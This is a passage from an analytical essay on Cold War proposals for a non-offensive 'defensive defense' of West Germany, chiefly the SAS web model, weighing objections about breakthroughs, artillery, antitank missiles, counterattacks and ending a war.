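The objection is decisive against Afheldt's first model, which had no line at which the defense was supposed to stop the enemy. It also counts against Löser, whom both Mahncke and Magenheimer placed close to Afheldt. Löser may have disagreed, since he published a 1980 article titled "Forward Defense in the Federal Republic of Germany." The objection fails against Hannig, provided his barrier would have worked, and von Müller would have given up little more territory than NATO would have.

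SAS is the hardest case to judge. Mahncke conceded that Unterseher kept forward defense, but still classed the model with the others because it relied on fighting in depth. The depth given for SAS is 5 to 40 km greater than NATO's, but it marks where the attack would end, whereas NATO's marks where the main defense would begin. NATO also expected that it might have to fight deeper inside the corps areas, so the gap would have been smaller on a like-for-like comparison.

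The weakness of the SAS figure is that it was the group's own calculation. According to *Manoeuvre Warfare As A Challenge To The Former Strategic Concept*, the main belt of cities and industry began about 50 km from the border. By the SAS figure, the battle would have ended just short of this belt, so an invader who got 20 km further than SAS calculated would have been among the cities.

The plans that gave up the least ground also needed the most preparation near the border, and West German politics made this difficult. Schlör found that the most popular argument against barriers was the political one that trenches and fortifications would make the division of Germany look permanent. He suspected that the argument was weak, since nobody had established what the public thought, but the government was clearly wary. In 1984 a controversy broke out in West Germany over an American project for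 explosive pipes. Engineers would bury the plastic pipes empty in peacetime, fill them with liquid explosive in a crisis and, if necessary, detonate them to open an antitank ditch. Farmers could have kept working the land above them, yet the government was unwilling to consider installing them on a large scale. The SAS plan called for sensors and mines in a strip 14 km deep, which would have been much harder to hide.

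## The objection that a thin defense can be broken through

Many soldiers doubted that a thin defense would stop a Soviet attack at all. An army spread over a wide zone is weak at every point, and the attacker chooses where to strike. Critics expected a Soviet commander to break through a network of infantry and get his tanks to the other side before the defender could gather enough force to close the gap.

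Conetta and Knight tried to answer these critics in 1990 and listed Charles Dick, Stephen Flanagan and David Gates among them. They reduced the possible attacks to three kinds. Fast armored groups could slip through gaps in the defense, artillery could blast a corridor through it for the tanks, or infantry with artillery support could go in ahead of the tanks and clear out the missile teams. Conetta and Knight thought the infantry attack had a better chance than the artillery corridor.

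### How an attacker breaks through

Soviet commanders had to mass their tanks to break through, but massed tanks were a good target for NATO's nuclear weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *Checking Soviet Armor's Threat to NATO* (1988) describes how they planned to solve this problem. Soviet divisions would first attack along the whole West German border. This would force NATO to stretch its smaller army to match, and it would keep the Soviet forces too dispersed to be worth a nuclear strike. Once the fighting had exposed weak points in NATO's line, the Soviets would concentrate their forces there.

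An attacker needs only a small overall advantage to break through a thin defense. According to a US Army staff estimate quoted by the Heritage Foundation, a lead of 1.5 to 1 along the front was enough to guarantee 5 or 6 to 1 on a few chosen axes. Suppose that 30 divisions each defend 25 km of a 750 km front against 45 attacking divisions. The attacker can send 15 divisions against three of the defenders, a ratio of 5 to 1, and still have 30 to keep the other 27 busy.

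Artillery opens the attack at the chosen place. David Isby, an American writer on Soviet weapons whom Conetta and Knight cite, estimated that the Soviets might use 80 to 100 guns and 10,000 to 20,000 shells per kilometer of front. The shelling kills some defenders and keeps the rest under cover while engineers clear lanes through the minefields. Tanks and infantry then assault together on a front of a few kilometers. When the leading regiments are worn down, fresh ones pass through them, so the defenders have no time to repair the line.

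A hole a few kilometers wide exposes the units on either side to attack from the flank and soon from behind, so they must turn, retreat or risk encirclement. It also brings headquarters, depots and airfields within reach of tanks. The Heritage Foundation estimated that as many as 90 percent of NATO's most valuable military installations were within 180 miles (290 km) of the border. The defender has to bring up reserves faster than the attacker can widen the hole.

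NATO's own line was vulnerable to a breakthrough. John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, argued in 1982 that the Soviets could not win quickly in Europe. In *Mearsheimer's Folly* (2017), White used British government papers to argue that he was wrong. In the British sector, two armored divisions were to defend a 65 km front, with a third in reserve. Planners expected at least two Soviet tank armies to attack there. The division guarding the rear, some 100 km back, consisted mainly of reservists with few antitank weapons. Some rear units rode in carriers whose armor would stop only small-caliber bullets, and others had only trucks.

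The American analyst Canby (1978) argued in *Short (and Long) War Responses*, a study for the Pentagon, that the Soviets would find and go through any gaps in a static line, and that if the line was strong everywhere, they could batter it with one echelon after another until it gave way. He concluded that successful defenses against tanks had historically depended on operational reserves, large mobile formations that a commander keeps back until he knows where the main attack is. NATO had hardly any. Each corps kept little more than a brigade in reserve, and each of the two army groups had one West German division. Afheldt's first model would have had no such reserves at all.

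### Force-to-space ratios

Soldiers measure how thin a defense is by its force-to-space ratio, the number of troops or divisions for each stretch of front. The usual argument was that attackers advance slowly when this ratio is above a certain minimum, because they have to fight through prepared positions. Below it, they find unguarded routes, encircle the defenders and fight a war of movement, which favors the side that is already moving.

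Biddle, Gray and colleagues (1991), in *Defense at Low Force Levels*, reported that most estimates of the minimum force needed to hold a front were about one division for every 25 to 30 km. Schlör, in *Parameters*, gave a wider range of 25 to 60 km for an American heavy division, depending on the terrain. He also cited NATO's standard for reserves, roughly one division held back for every three at the front.

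People who believed in such a minimum generally thought it did not depend on the size of the attacking army. A defender below it could lose to an enemy no stronger than himself, so the minimum became an argument against any large cut in NATO's forces. According to Conetta and Knight, Flanagan and his colleague Andrew Hamilton calculated in 1988 that NATO needed the equivalent of 40 divisions for a robust defense of the central front, and would have only 43 to 45 until the American reserves arrived. General Galvin also warned that terrain and force-to-space ratios would soon limit reductions.

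The SAS web looks far too thin to hold if judged by troops per kilometer of front. Each forward battalion would have had about 700 men for 12 km. On a stretch that NATO would have given to one division, the web would have had about 1,600 infantrymen in the first 12 km behind the mined strip and about 5,000 in its whole forward half.

Conetta and Knight replied with Liddell Hart's distinction between the force needed to hold one sector under attack and the force needed to cover an entire front. The second depends heavily on time. If reserves can reach any threatened sector before the attacker has gone far, the defender needs fewer troops in total, so slowing the attacker reduces the number needed. Infantry and obstacles could do this, and most of the infantry could be reservists. Conetta and Knight also thought the estimates were out of date. In 1979 the US Army reckoned that its mechanized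 divisions in Europe had about five times the firepower of an armored division in 1950, yet the front that planners expected a division to hold had not widened in proportion. This second argument is less convincing, since the attacker's firepower had grown too.

Biddle and his colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that serves the Pentagon, then tested the idea of a fixed minimum troop density. They wrote equations relating density to the outcome of a battle and checked them with controlled experiments in JANUS, a detailed combat simulation from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They concluded that the idea was largely incorrect. Thinner defenses do favor the attacker, but how much depends on the size of the attacking army and on both sides' weapons and doctrine. The question also mattered outside Germany. They pointed out that Pakistan had half as many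 troops as NATO to guard a border with India twice as long as the inner-German border.

This finding helps the case for the web, because it implies that a low density does not by itself mean the web would fail. But the optimism of Biddle's group depended on two conditions. The defender had to adapt his doctrine to a thinly held battlefield, as SAS proposed, and the attacker had to accept cuts in his forces as well. There were no such cuts when SAS published its plan in 1988, so the web would have had to delay the full Soviet army of that year very effectively.

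Schlör cited a 1988 study by the US Congressional Budget Office in which an elaborate barrier system 20 km deep delayed a simulated Warsaw Pact attack by about three days, though NATO still lost a great deal of territory in the north. He considered the model rather simplistic. He also noted that an attacker could reduce the delay, for example by buying more engineer vehicles, shifting the main thrust to a sector with fewer obstacles, or flying troops over the barrier.

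### Armored groups in the gaps

Critics thought an infantry net would favor Soviet operational maneuver groups. A group could look for the seams between battalions, drive through along several widely separated routes and leave the infantry behind. Stopping it would take tanks and heavy firepower in the right place, and the critics did not think an area defense had enough of either.

Conetta and Knight answered that the SAS model included a considerable armored force, and that its infantry had more than the usual light weapons and so could fire well beyond its own positions. They also thought the web would have fewer blind spots than NATO's line, because its teams covered all the ground to a depth of more than 70 km and would see intruders early enough to report where they were going. Any group that did get through would do less harm than it would to NATO's existing army, because the web had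 many small depots and command posts and few large ones.

Detecting an attacking force, however, would not have been enough to stop it. A forward battalion would have had about one soldier for every 20 hectares. Tanks could have driven between most of its teams, so the battalion would have relied mainly on the mines and artillery fire that those teams could call down. The web would have done more harm to the trucks that followed, since a small team with a machine gun can destroy a fuel truck. Maneuver groups planned to operate for a time without normal supply lines, so losing trucks would have hurt them less than it would have hurt ordinary divisions.

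SAS set aside 550 security companies and 35 mobile battalions to guard the rear areas behind the web. A maneuver group that got through would therefore have met organized resistance, though 35 battalions spread over the rest of West Germany could not have been strong everywhere. The SAS model seems to have been at least as well protected against a breakthrough as the British corps, whose rear division had few weapons that could stop a tank. In Afheldt's first model, only the fixed rocket artillery could hit a group that got past the teams.

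### A corridor blasted by artillery

Infantry in the open is very vulnerable to shellfire, and the Soviet army had a great deal of artillery. In 1976 the West German army's infantry school at Hammelburg simulated a large Soviet artillery offensive, and Conetta and Knight report the results. Infantry dug in the traditional way lost 30 percent of its men, which soldiers generally regard as the point at which a unit stops functioning. Squads with overhead cover lost only 10 percent. Mechanized infantry lost up to 40 percent of its vehicles, and a quarter of the tanks could no longer move. Infantry with overhead cover therefore did better than the heavy units that NATO counted on to close a breakthrough.

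The SAS teams would have had shelters too, and they would have been much more widely scattered than ordinary infantry. To estimate what the scattering was worth, Conetta and Knight began with a figure from Soviet artillery tables. An infantry battalion in prepared positions on 7 square km would lose 3 percent of its strength for every 100 tons of shells, so it would take 1,000 tons to inflict 30 percent losses. A forward SAS battalion would have occupied 144 square km, about 20 times as much ground. If its losses fell in proportion, 100 tons would cause a loss of only about 0.15 percent. Conetta and Knight thought this was too much to expect and assumed 0.7 percent instead. The tonnage for 30 percent losses is then

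30 ÷ 0.7 × 100 ≈ 4,300 tons.

They also argued that battalions trained to fight in small independent teams could lose half their men before they stopped functioning, which raises the artillery ammunition needed to stop one battalion to about 7,100 tons. Stopping all three battalions in a sector 12 km wide and 36 km deep would take some 21,400 tons. They estimated that this was most of the artillery ammunition available to a Soviet army, a formation of several divisions, and that firing it would have destroyed less than 1 percent of the SAS force.

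The estimate depends on an assumed loss rate of 0.7 percent, which Conetta and Knight called conservative but did not derive. Other loss rates give very different results.

| Loss per 100 tons of shells | Tons for 30% losses, one battalion | Tons for 50% losses, one battalion | Tons for 50% losses, all three battalions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (the Soviet figure for 7 square km) | 1,000 | 1,700 | 5,000 |
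| 1.5% | 2,000 | 3,300 | 10,000 |
| 0.7% (Conetta and Knight) | 4,300 | 7,100 | 21,400 |
| 0.146% (in proportion to area) | 20,600 | 34,300 | 102,900 |

The most realistic row depends mostly on whether the attacker knows where the defenders are. If Soviet gunners had fired blindly into 144 square km, most shells would have hit empty fields, and losses would have been close to those in the bottom row. If scouts and drones had located the occupied positions, the gunners could have ignored the ground between them, and losses would have been closer to those in the top row. The camouflage, spare positions and false signals in the SAS plan were therefore as important as the spacing between teams.

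The calculation also assumes that the attacker wants to clear the whole sector, but he only needs a way through. If he shells a corridor 4 km wide, a third of the sector, he needs a third of the ammunition. At Conetta and Knight's loss rate, that is about 7,100 tons for the full 36 km, including about 2,400 tons for the first battalion. Isby's estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 shells per kilometer comes to 900 to 3,500 tons for a corridor of that width, if the shells weigh between 22 and 44 kg, like the standard Soviet 122 mm and 152 mm types. A normal Soviet bombardment might therefore have been enough to break the first battalion in the corridor. The attacker would have had to repeat it twice to reach the end of the forward half.

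An attacker does not have to kill the defenders to break through. A missile team that stays in its shelter for the 20 minutes a tank battalion takes to drive past has failed to stop it, even if every man survives.

An attacker who clears only a narrow corridor leaves the antitank teams on both sides of it alive. The Milan, the main portable antitank missile in Western Europe, could hit a tank about 2 km away, so teams just outside a 4 km corridor could have covered all of it. The attacker would have had to widen the corridor, blind the flanks with smoke or accept the losses. Conetta and Knight also pointed out that the attacker's guns and supply columns would be exposed to attack as they moved forward into West Germany. Carrying 7,100 tons of shells would take more than 1,400 truckloads at five tons each. Conetta and Knight conceded that some weapons would have made the attack easier, particularly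 aerosol explosives dropped from aircraft, which kill infantry more efficiently than shells. But the aircraft would have had to fly through the web's air defenses.

A Soviet commander could probably have opened a corridor like this in one or two places, but he would have moved slowly, taken heavy losses and revealed where he was going.

### Why missiles alone were not enough

Afheldt's teams relied on the guided antitank missile, which had gained its reputation in October 1973, three years before he published his book. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with portable Soviet missiles and rocket launchers, and Israeli tanks that counterattacked with little infantry or artillery support suffered heavy losses. Some Western observers concluded that cheap missiles had ended the dominance of the tank.

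Other soldiers concluded from the rest of the war that missiles were still dangerous but worked best alongside guns, tanks and mines. The operator of an early missile had to steer it all the way to the target, which took more than 20 seconds at long range, and smoke, machine-gun fire or a nearby shell could spoil his aim during that time. Within days, the Israelis were using artillery, mortars and infantry to keep the missile crews under cover. On October 14 the Egyptians sent tanks beyond the ground their missile infantry held and lost more than 200 tanks, mostly to Israeli tank fire. Critics made a similar point when they called Afheldt's first model one-dimensional, meaning that it gave the attacker only one problem to solve.

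Static lines had a poor record against armored attacks, and in 1978 Canby did not expect the new antitank weapons to change that. He thought Soviet forces could absorb and replace heavy losses, and that the West, as then organized, could not. A defense that worked only by attrition, destroying tanks until the attacker ran out, therefore favored the Soviet side.

Soviet engineers then made each missile less effective. From 1986 they fitted their newer tanks with reactive armor, blocks of explosive that go off when a warhead strikes and reduce its penetration. The Heritage Foundation estimated that about 80 percent of Soviet tanks in East Germany had it by 1988, and that it made up to 95 percent of NATO's hand-held antitank weapons largely ineffective. Even the heavier American TOW missile, which was fired from vehicles and helicopters, had only a 40 percent chance of destroying a T-80 tank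 with reactive armor. At that rate, destroying the 328 tanks of one Soviet tank division would have taken about 820 hits.

These figures are probably near the pessimistic end. The foundation was arguing for more antitank weapons, and it took much of its information on reactive armor from published interviews with one analyst at a defense contractor. Reactive armor's advantage was also temporary. The US Army was already receiving a version of TOW with a small charge on a probe in its nose, which set off the reactive armor before the main warhead arrived. The portable Milan missile had also done well recently. Chad's army had used it to destroy Soviet-built Libyan tanks, and the British had used it against dug-in Argentine troops in the Falklands. But a defender could not choose when to fight, and one who relied on a single weapon would have been in serious trouble if attacked while the armor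 was ahead.

Missile crews were also exposed and short of ammunition. A soldier firing the American Dragon missile had to stay visible from the waist up until the missile hit. White found a British memorandum forecasting that the army would not have five days' stock of Milan missiles until 1987 or 1988. In 1981 the British chiefs of staff told the government that their army in Germany could not sustain a conventional war for more than four days. An infantry net would have made the shortage worse, because an attack on a narrow front meets only a few of the teams and the missiles issued to the others would have been in the wrong place.

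SAS, which had rejected a pure missile net for much the same reason, mixed its weapons and gave the forces in West Germany a good deal of heavier equipment. Conetta and Knight list 5,000 artillery pieces and heavy mortars, 1,350 launchers for antitank drones, 1,150 armored vehicles with guns, 400 rocket launchers and 650 transport helicopters adapted to attack tanks. Reactive armor offers little protection against a mine under the tracks, and an artillery observer does not have to expose himself for long. Critics could fairly call Afheldt's first model one-dimensional, but that charge is hard to apply to SAS.

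### Infantry ahead of the tanks

In an infantry assault on the net, a short bombardment would keep the missile teams under cover while Soviet infantry arrived in armored carriers or helicopters. The infantry would find the missile positions, attack them or direct artillery onto them, and secure the ground for the tanks. The Israelis had done something close to this on a smaller scale in 1973, and the Soviets had plenty of infantry, since most of their divisions were motorized rifle divisions.

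A Dutch defense ministry study supported the critics. It found that infantry attacks supported by artillery could severely weaken a defense built mainly to stop tanks. The defense minister, Jacob de Ruiter, drew on the study in a June 1985 memorandum on new technology and conventional defense. Flanagan cited the memorandum in his 1988 article "Nonoffensive Defense Is Overrated," and Conetta and Knight accepted it as evidence that such an attack was feasible. The finding applied to any defense that specialized in killing tanks, which would have included parts of NATO's army as well as Afheldt's teams.

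Conetta and Knight argued that the attack would fail against SAS for a different reason. Most of the web infantry would survive the bombardment in its shelters, and the defender would learn from the bombardment where the attack was coming. The infantry could then stay hidden and call down mortar and artillery fire on the Soviet troops, who would now be on foot or in lightly armored carriers. The mobile battalions could attack what was left.

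They found support in the British soldier and writer Richard Simpkin, who had considered a similar combination of net and mobile force. Simpkin thought the purpose of the net was to deny the enemy movement, and that the number of tanks it destroyed was secondary. The net had to threaten the attacker enough that he would bring up massed infantry and make it dismount to clear the difficult ground. Simpkin wrote that anyone who had cleared such ground under threat of fire would know how much it slowed an attacker.

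Simpkin's argument is the best reply to the whole objection. Soviet plans depended on speed, but infantry searching woods and villages for hidden teams advances a few kilometers a day at best against real opposition. Getting through a web 72 km deep this way could have taken weeks. Even if the infantry had destroyed every team it found, NATO would have gained time, which it lacked most.

The reply depends on communications and artillery. A team hidden in a cellar cannot slow the attackers unless it can reach a battery that has shells to fire, and if they cut its cable and jam its radio, they can bypass it. The SAS plan called for buried cables and gave every battalion its own company of mortars or other indirect-fire weapons, so that the teams would not depend entirely on the division's guns. Afheldt's teams had fewer weapons to call on, and his first model had no mobile force to threaten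 the attacker's infantry. The Dutch finding is therefore much more damaging to his plan than to the SAS plan.

Canby would have disagreed with both designers about how much infantry could do. He thought reservist territorial forces could delay a surprise attack, tie down enemy troops and screen tank movements, but could not withstand a full combined attack by tanks, infantry and artillery. He would have trusted them against regular troops only in secondary sectors and special terrain, and he wanted heavy mobile forces to win the battle. SAS gave its infantry much the same supporting tasks, so Canby and SAS disagreed mostly about how many tanks were needed to support it. Canby proposed using reservists to triple the number of West European divisions, with half of the new ones mobile, while raising the cost of the armies by less than 30 percent. SAS proposed cutting the number of tanks by about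 two thirds.

### The simulations and the size of the spider

The most direct evidence on the SAS model came from computer simulations of battles that three West German analysts, Hofmann, Huber and Steiger, ran in the mid-1980s. Conetta and Knight report two of the results. In one simulation, SAS infantry battalions without any mobile units wore down three Soviet motorized rifle regiments, which attacked one after another, before any of them reached a depth of 80 km. In the other, a single battalion-sized SAS cavalry unit, supported by division and corps artillery but without the infantry web, wore down the same three regiments within 20 km.

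Conetta and Knight saw these results as supporting the SAS plan, and the results do refute the idea that light infantry would simply collapse. But 80 km is almost the combined depth of the mined strip and the web, and about twice the 35 to 45 km within which SAS expected to win. On its own, the web would have let the enemy well into the main belt of cities and industry. The cavalry and the guns did much better, as officers who trusted armor would have predicted. Since the cavalry had the artillery of a division and a corps behind it, the result may have been due more to the guns than to the vehicles.

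Both simulations were also small. Three regiments amount to less than one division, and a breakthrough attack would have used several divisions. Neither of the reported cases combined the web with the mobile force, although the SAS plan depended on each making the other stronger. Barriers and fixed positions were also hard to simulate, according to Schlör's article in Parameters. Designers either had to guess how much the obstacles would delay the attacker or left out his countermeasures, and Schlör thought this difficulty tended to make barriers look worse than they were.

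The mobile force would still have had to reach the right place in time. The 150 forward battalions would have covered a front of about 600 km, divided into 50 sectors 12 km wide. Spread evenly, the 2,350 tanks would have come to 47 per sector, while a Soviet tank division had 328 and a tank army had several divisions. By stripping the front for 60 km on either side of the threatened sector, SAS would have assembled just over 500 tanks, along with whatever helicopters and drones it could send.

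At 20 km an hour, the farthest of those tanks would have taken three hours to arrive, not counting the time to recognize the main attack and give the orders. If the web had held the attacker to 4 km an hour, he would have gone 12 km by then and would still have been in the first belt of infantry. If he had found a gap or blasted a corridor and kept up 15 km an hour, he would have gone 45 km, as far as SAS ever expected him to get.

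## The objection that it cannot retake ground or end a war

If the SAS web had stopped a Soviet attack 40 km inside West Germany, Soviet troops would still have held those 40 km, with their bases in East Germany intact behind them. Critics thought the designers of defensive defense had no answer to this. They tended to argue at once that an army with few or no tanks could not push the invader out, that he could withdraw across his own border, rebuild in safety and attack again, and that NATO would have no means of making him end the war. Each complaint needs its own answer, because an army could retake all the lost ground without touching the invader's bases, and could destroy the bases too without making him negotiate.

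### Why officers wanted to strike back

NATO had committed itself to more than stopping an attack. The military objective in its 1968 strategy document was to "preserve and restore the integrity and security of NATO." In *An Option of Offense in the Defense of Europe*, Bolin (1988), a US Army colonel, took this wording to imply offensive action. Bolin also quoted General Rogers as saying that NATO was firmly committed to counterattacking to recover any territory an aggressor occupied, and that its plans reflected this.

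Bagnall, then NATO's commander in the north, made the usual military argument in 1984 that an outnumbered army that only reacted to Soviet moves would be ground down in a battle of attrition, so NATO had to seize the initiative early. The tank numbers support his argument if tanks mostly fight tanks. By NATO's 1982 count, the alliance would have had to destroy about 3.5 tanks for each one it lost just to run out at the same time as the enemy. The designers of defensive defense hoped to avoid this problem by destroying tanks with mines, missiles and artillery, but that helps only while the enemy keeps advancing.

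Frandsen (1990), in *Counterblitz*, studied four counteroffensives to find out why they had worked or failed. In the one that best fits the theory, Soviet armies opened a gap 100 km wide and 200 km deep in the German front in early 1943. The Soviet high command thought the Germans were collapsing and pressed on. Erich von Manstein, the German commander, pulled back to shorten his front and took armored divisions out of the line, rather than using his reserves to plug the gap. He waited until Soviet tanks were less than 60 km from his headquarters, then struck their flanks from two directions. Many of the Soviet tanks had run out of fuel, and within a month he had retaken Kharkov.

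Frandsen, a US Army major, concluded that a defender should let the attack exhaust itself, then strike at the enemy's supply lines with a force formed from units that have already been fighting. The defender also needs control of the air over the sector. Afheldt's first model met none of these conditions except perhaps the exhaustion of the attacker. But West Germany could not have copied Manstein either. Manstein could let the enemy advance 200 km because the land he gave up was Soviet. The same advance from the inner-German border would have brought Soviet tanks most of the way to the Rhine.

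Soviet officers also believed in striking back, even when their government turned toward defense. According to *Defense and Counteroffensive Under the New Soviet Military Doctrine* (Hines and Mahoney, 1991), the concepts for a European war that the Soviet military developed between 1987 and 1989 put much more weight on large-scale defensive operations but kept a counteroffensive phase.

### Counterattacks at home and offensives across the border

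The word "counterattack" can describe two battalions hitting the flank of a Soviet column near Hanover or, in loose usage, several corps marching on Berlin. Retaking West German ground requires many small attacks and some larger ones, all on West German soil. Bolin admitted that the allies did not accept a large invasion of the East, even in retaliation. He also thought NATO's peacetime forces were too small to hold the front, guard the rear and launch a general offensive at the same time. Other officers were more ambitious. In *Nine Days to Oder*, Handley and Karemaa proposed an alternative NATO strategy. The title refers to the river between East Germany and Poland.

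The West German models differed on the same point. The Social Democratic politician Karsten Voigt compared six of them in Bertram, Lamers and colleagues (1988), an issue of *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*. Löser, von Bülow and von Müller kept armor for retaking ground and did not require it to stop at the border. Löser planned for ground forces to go up to 40 km into Warsaw Pact territory. The other two did not rule out such attacks, because they wanted an aggressor to fear them.

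Von Bülow and von Müller argued that Moscow would have to fear these attacks only if it attacked first, because the armor they proposed could not beat an enemy that the infantry had not already worn down. Voigt replied that this was a very low standard for an army that was supposed to be unable to invade. Neither alliance could expect to overrun the other's intact forces in 1988, so both might already have met that standard.

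The SAS design included tanks but gave them no missions across the border. Its heavy units were to fight in open country and retake lost ground there. The objection that the defender could not push the invader out therefore does not apply to the design in principle. The remaining question is whether 2,350 tanks were enough.

Grin and Unterseher also answered Bagnall's argument about the initiative. They thought NATO's officers confused initiative with movement. In their view, the side with the initiative sets the terms to which the other must respond. They compared the web to Ruth in the Old Testament, who lies down at Boaz's feet and leaves him no choice but to marry her. An invader in the web would likewise spend his time reacting to what the defender did. This is a fair description of an attacker who has to keep moving, but not of one who is satisfied with what he has already taken.

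Afheldt pointed out to his critics that NATO's existing army could not promise to recover lost ground either. Voigt, who was skeptical of much in the alternative models, agreed that once an attacker had broken through the forward defense, NATO's only remaining option would have been nuclear escalation. Bolin was more hopeful, but he counted 94 NATO divisions against the 78 that the Warsaw Pact could mass for a surprise attack. His NATO total was more than twice the alliance's own 1982 count and presumably included many divisions far from the central front.

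NATO had many more tanks than SAS, and its supply columns could follow them anywhere. But it was short of uncommitted divisions, and most of its tanks would have been holding their own sectors when the order to counterattack came.

### The attacker's safe base

Under the SAS plan, NATO would not have attacked targets in Warsaw Pact territory. Its air force would have shrunk to light fighters that defended West German airspace alongside ground-based missiles. Soviet railheads, ammunition depots and airfields in East Germany could therefore have operated without interruption. A commander whose first attack had failed could have withdrawn, brought up fresh units and tried again in another sector.

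Even if the web had ruined every Warsaw Pact division in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, the 38 divisions in the western Soviet Union could still have assembled within sight of the border. Grin and Unterseher expected the depth of the web to let the defender fight repeatedly and win "cumulative victories." But by a second attack in the same sector, the invader would already have blown up or cleared many of the mines and would have known where most of the surviving positions were. Under the SAS plan, the defender could have moved in battalions from quieter sectors, but that would have thinned the web there.

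Bolin argued that if NATO limited itself to defense, Moscow would risk only its combat losses, because its hold on Eastern Europe would never be in danger. He wanted NATO to make destroying Soviet forces in Eastern Europe a war aim, and hoped this would loosen Moscow's control there.

A ground offensive would have pushed the safe base farther east without eliminating it. The Oder is roughly 250 km east of the inner-German border, and an army that reached it would still have had Poland and the whole Soviet Union in front of it. Mengelkamp and Vincent make this point about a war with Russia today. Even if NATO defeated the first invasion, Russia could rebuild its forces on territory protected by its nuclear weapons, and Moscow would be out of reach. Any nuclear power has protected territory like this, whatever kind of army its opponent builds.

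Aircraft and missiles can damage a base that tanks cannot safely reach. The safe-base argument is therefore strong against the models that gave up long-range fire, such as SAS, but rather weak as an argument for tank armies, though some critics used it to defend NATO's armored divisions.

### Nuclear weapons and the drive east

Grin and Unterseher conceded that the army they proposed could not pursue a defeated invader into its own territory, and that soldiers throughout history had considered the counteroffensive essential. They gave it up because a side that crossed the border would have to reckon with nuclear retaliation, "however irrational and self-defeating" that might be. Afheldt had warned that tanks massed for a counteroffensive would make a tempting target. NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing West Germany, and it had little reason to expect more restraint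 from a Soviet government that was losing East Germany.

Bolin did not believe that attacking Soviet forces in Eastern Europe would put the allies at additional risk or provoke escalation, and described such attacks as a matter of setting priorities among targets. This is the weakest part of his case, because he also wanted NATO to threaten what Moscow least wanted to lose, including the Communist Party's control over the Soviet bloc. A threat serious enough to deter Moscow could hardly have been as safe to carry out as he thought. His argument works better for an advance of a few kilometers, but nobody knew how far NATO could have gone before Moscow's view of the war changed.

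Two of Frandsen's own cases support the designers' worry. In September 1950 American troops landed at Inchon, far behind the North Korean army that had overrun most of South Korea. That army collapsed, and South Korea recovered most of its territory within weeks. The American-led forces then went on into North Korea. China intervened, and the war lasted until 1953 and ended close to where it had begun. In October 1973 the Israelis crossed the Suez Canal and surrounded an Egyptian army. The Soviet Union threatened to send troops, and the United States put its forces worldwide, including nuclear ones, on higher alert. Neither war went nuclear, but both became much more dangerous once the defender moved beyond the ground he had been defending.

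According to Mengelkamp and Vincent, the West German government stated publicly that NATO would carry out no offensives on Warsaw Pact soil. An American commander who wanted to attack eastward would therefore have needed Bonn to reverse its position in the middle of a war and other allies to agree. Frandsen suggested that the NATO commander consider using the troops of a single nation, which would reduce the chance of a political veto and save time on conferences. Mengelkamp and Vincent would probably regard this suggestion as typical of the thinking they criticize, in which officers treat the conduct of a campaign as separate from the political decisions that govern it.

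An army able to attack across the border can look threatening in peacetime even if it plans to stay on home soil in wartime. *The Non-Offensive Defense of Europe*, a sympathetic review of the debate by the Canadian peace group Science for Peace, argued that plans for deep counterattacks were just what an aggressor would draw up. Such attacks had to come very early to succeed, so NATO might also have launched them on a false alarm.

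### Making the enemy stop

Winning battles does not end a war unless the other government decides to stop fighting. *Terminating major war in Europe*, an essay from the US Army War College, argued that ending the war was the only politically sensible objective in a major conflict between the superpowers. It concluded that neither NATO's political organization nor its forces had the flexibility to do so. American officers thus also criticized NATO's own strategy for lacking a way to end a war, the same objection raised against defensive defense.

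Deliberate escalation was NATO's official way of making Moscow stop, but nearly all the alternative models dropped it. Voigt found that all six models would have reduced NATO's nuclear weapons to a small force at sea, meant to deter a nuclear attack. Only Afheldt, who had gone furthest in giving up conventional offensives, did not entirely exclude using these weapons as a last, desperate signal to stop a war NATO was losing. This would have been a poor option, because Moscow would have had the larger arsenal and could have responded.

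The designers relied on exhausting the attacker instead. Voigt cited Mearsheimer's finding that the prospect of a long war of attrition deters conventional attack especially well, and thought Afheldt's net might do well by this measure. A Soviet leader who had planned for a quick victory and was still fighting on the Lüneburg Heath a month later would have had good reasons to look for a way out of the war, but fewer reasons to give back the ground he held.

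In Mengelkamp and Vincent's view, advocates of maneuver had no better answer. These advocates often accuse proponents of fixed defenses of having no theory of victory, but do not explain how a successful counterattack would bring a nuclear power to terms. The enemy can retreat across his border and keep fighting from there. A counteroffensive could still have improved the terms of a settlement, especially if it had trapped a large enemy force. The defender can also trap an enemy force on his own territory, as the Inchon landing nearly did, but he needs a mobile army to do it.

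### An invader who stops after 30 km

Defensive defense was probably most vulnerable to a small attack. Voigt noted that most of the models were designed only for a massive assault at short notice. He suspected that the more static ones would cope badly with an attack that had a narrow aim, which he thought likely if war grew out of an unplanned crisis.

In a hypothetical case, Soviet forces seize a strip 30 km deep and 100 km wide around Wolfsburg, the home of Volkswagen, then dig in and offer a ceasefire along the line they hold. The strip covers 3,000 square km, a little more than 1 percent of West Germany.

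Afheldt's first model called for about 25 men to every 10 to 15 square km, according to Voigt, with more near the border. At least 200 to 300 teams, or 5,000 to 7,500 men, would therefore have been inside the strip. Some would be dead and others in hiding with a few missiles left. Rocket launchers farther west could hit the whole strip, but much of what they hit would be West German. The teams' great advantage had been that the enemy had to drive past them, but now the Soviet troops would be under cover and the teams would have to cross open ground to reach them. Afheldt's army could have inflicted losses on the occupiers for months, but it had no means of ending the occupation. Hannig's army would have had the same problem, because the invader would already have crossed its barrier at the border.

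The SAS force would have been in better shape than either. The invader would have crossed the 14 km strip of sensors and mines and only 16 km of the web, about the first row of battalions and part of the second. SAS meant to hold back most of its armor until it knew where the enemy was going, so most of it should have survived. Its tanks could have attacked from depots just west of the ceasefire line, with web infantry screening them. The last 14 km would have been harder, because SAS had put no infantry or depots there and had filled the ground with its own mines. Trucks could have covered that distance, so a counterattack might have been slow but not impossible.

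The bigger problem was a shortage of tanks. Three Soviet tank divisions would have had almost 1,000 tanks in the strip. Soldiers often reckon that an attacker needs three times the strength of a prepared defender, which would mean about 3,000 tanks, more than SAS had on the whole front. An attacker needs that ratio only where he strikes, so SAS could have tried to retake the strip piece by piece, but many people would have died and much of Wolfsburg would have been destroyed.

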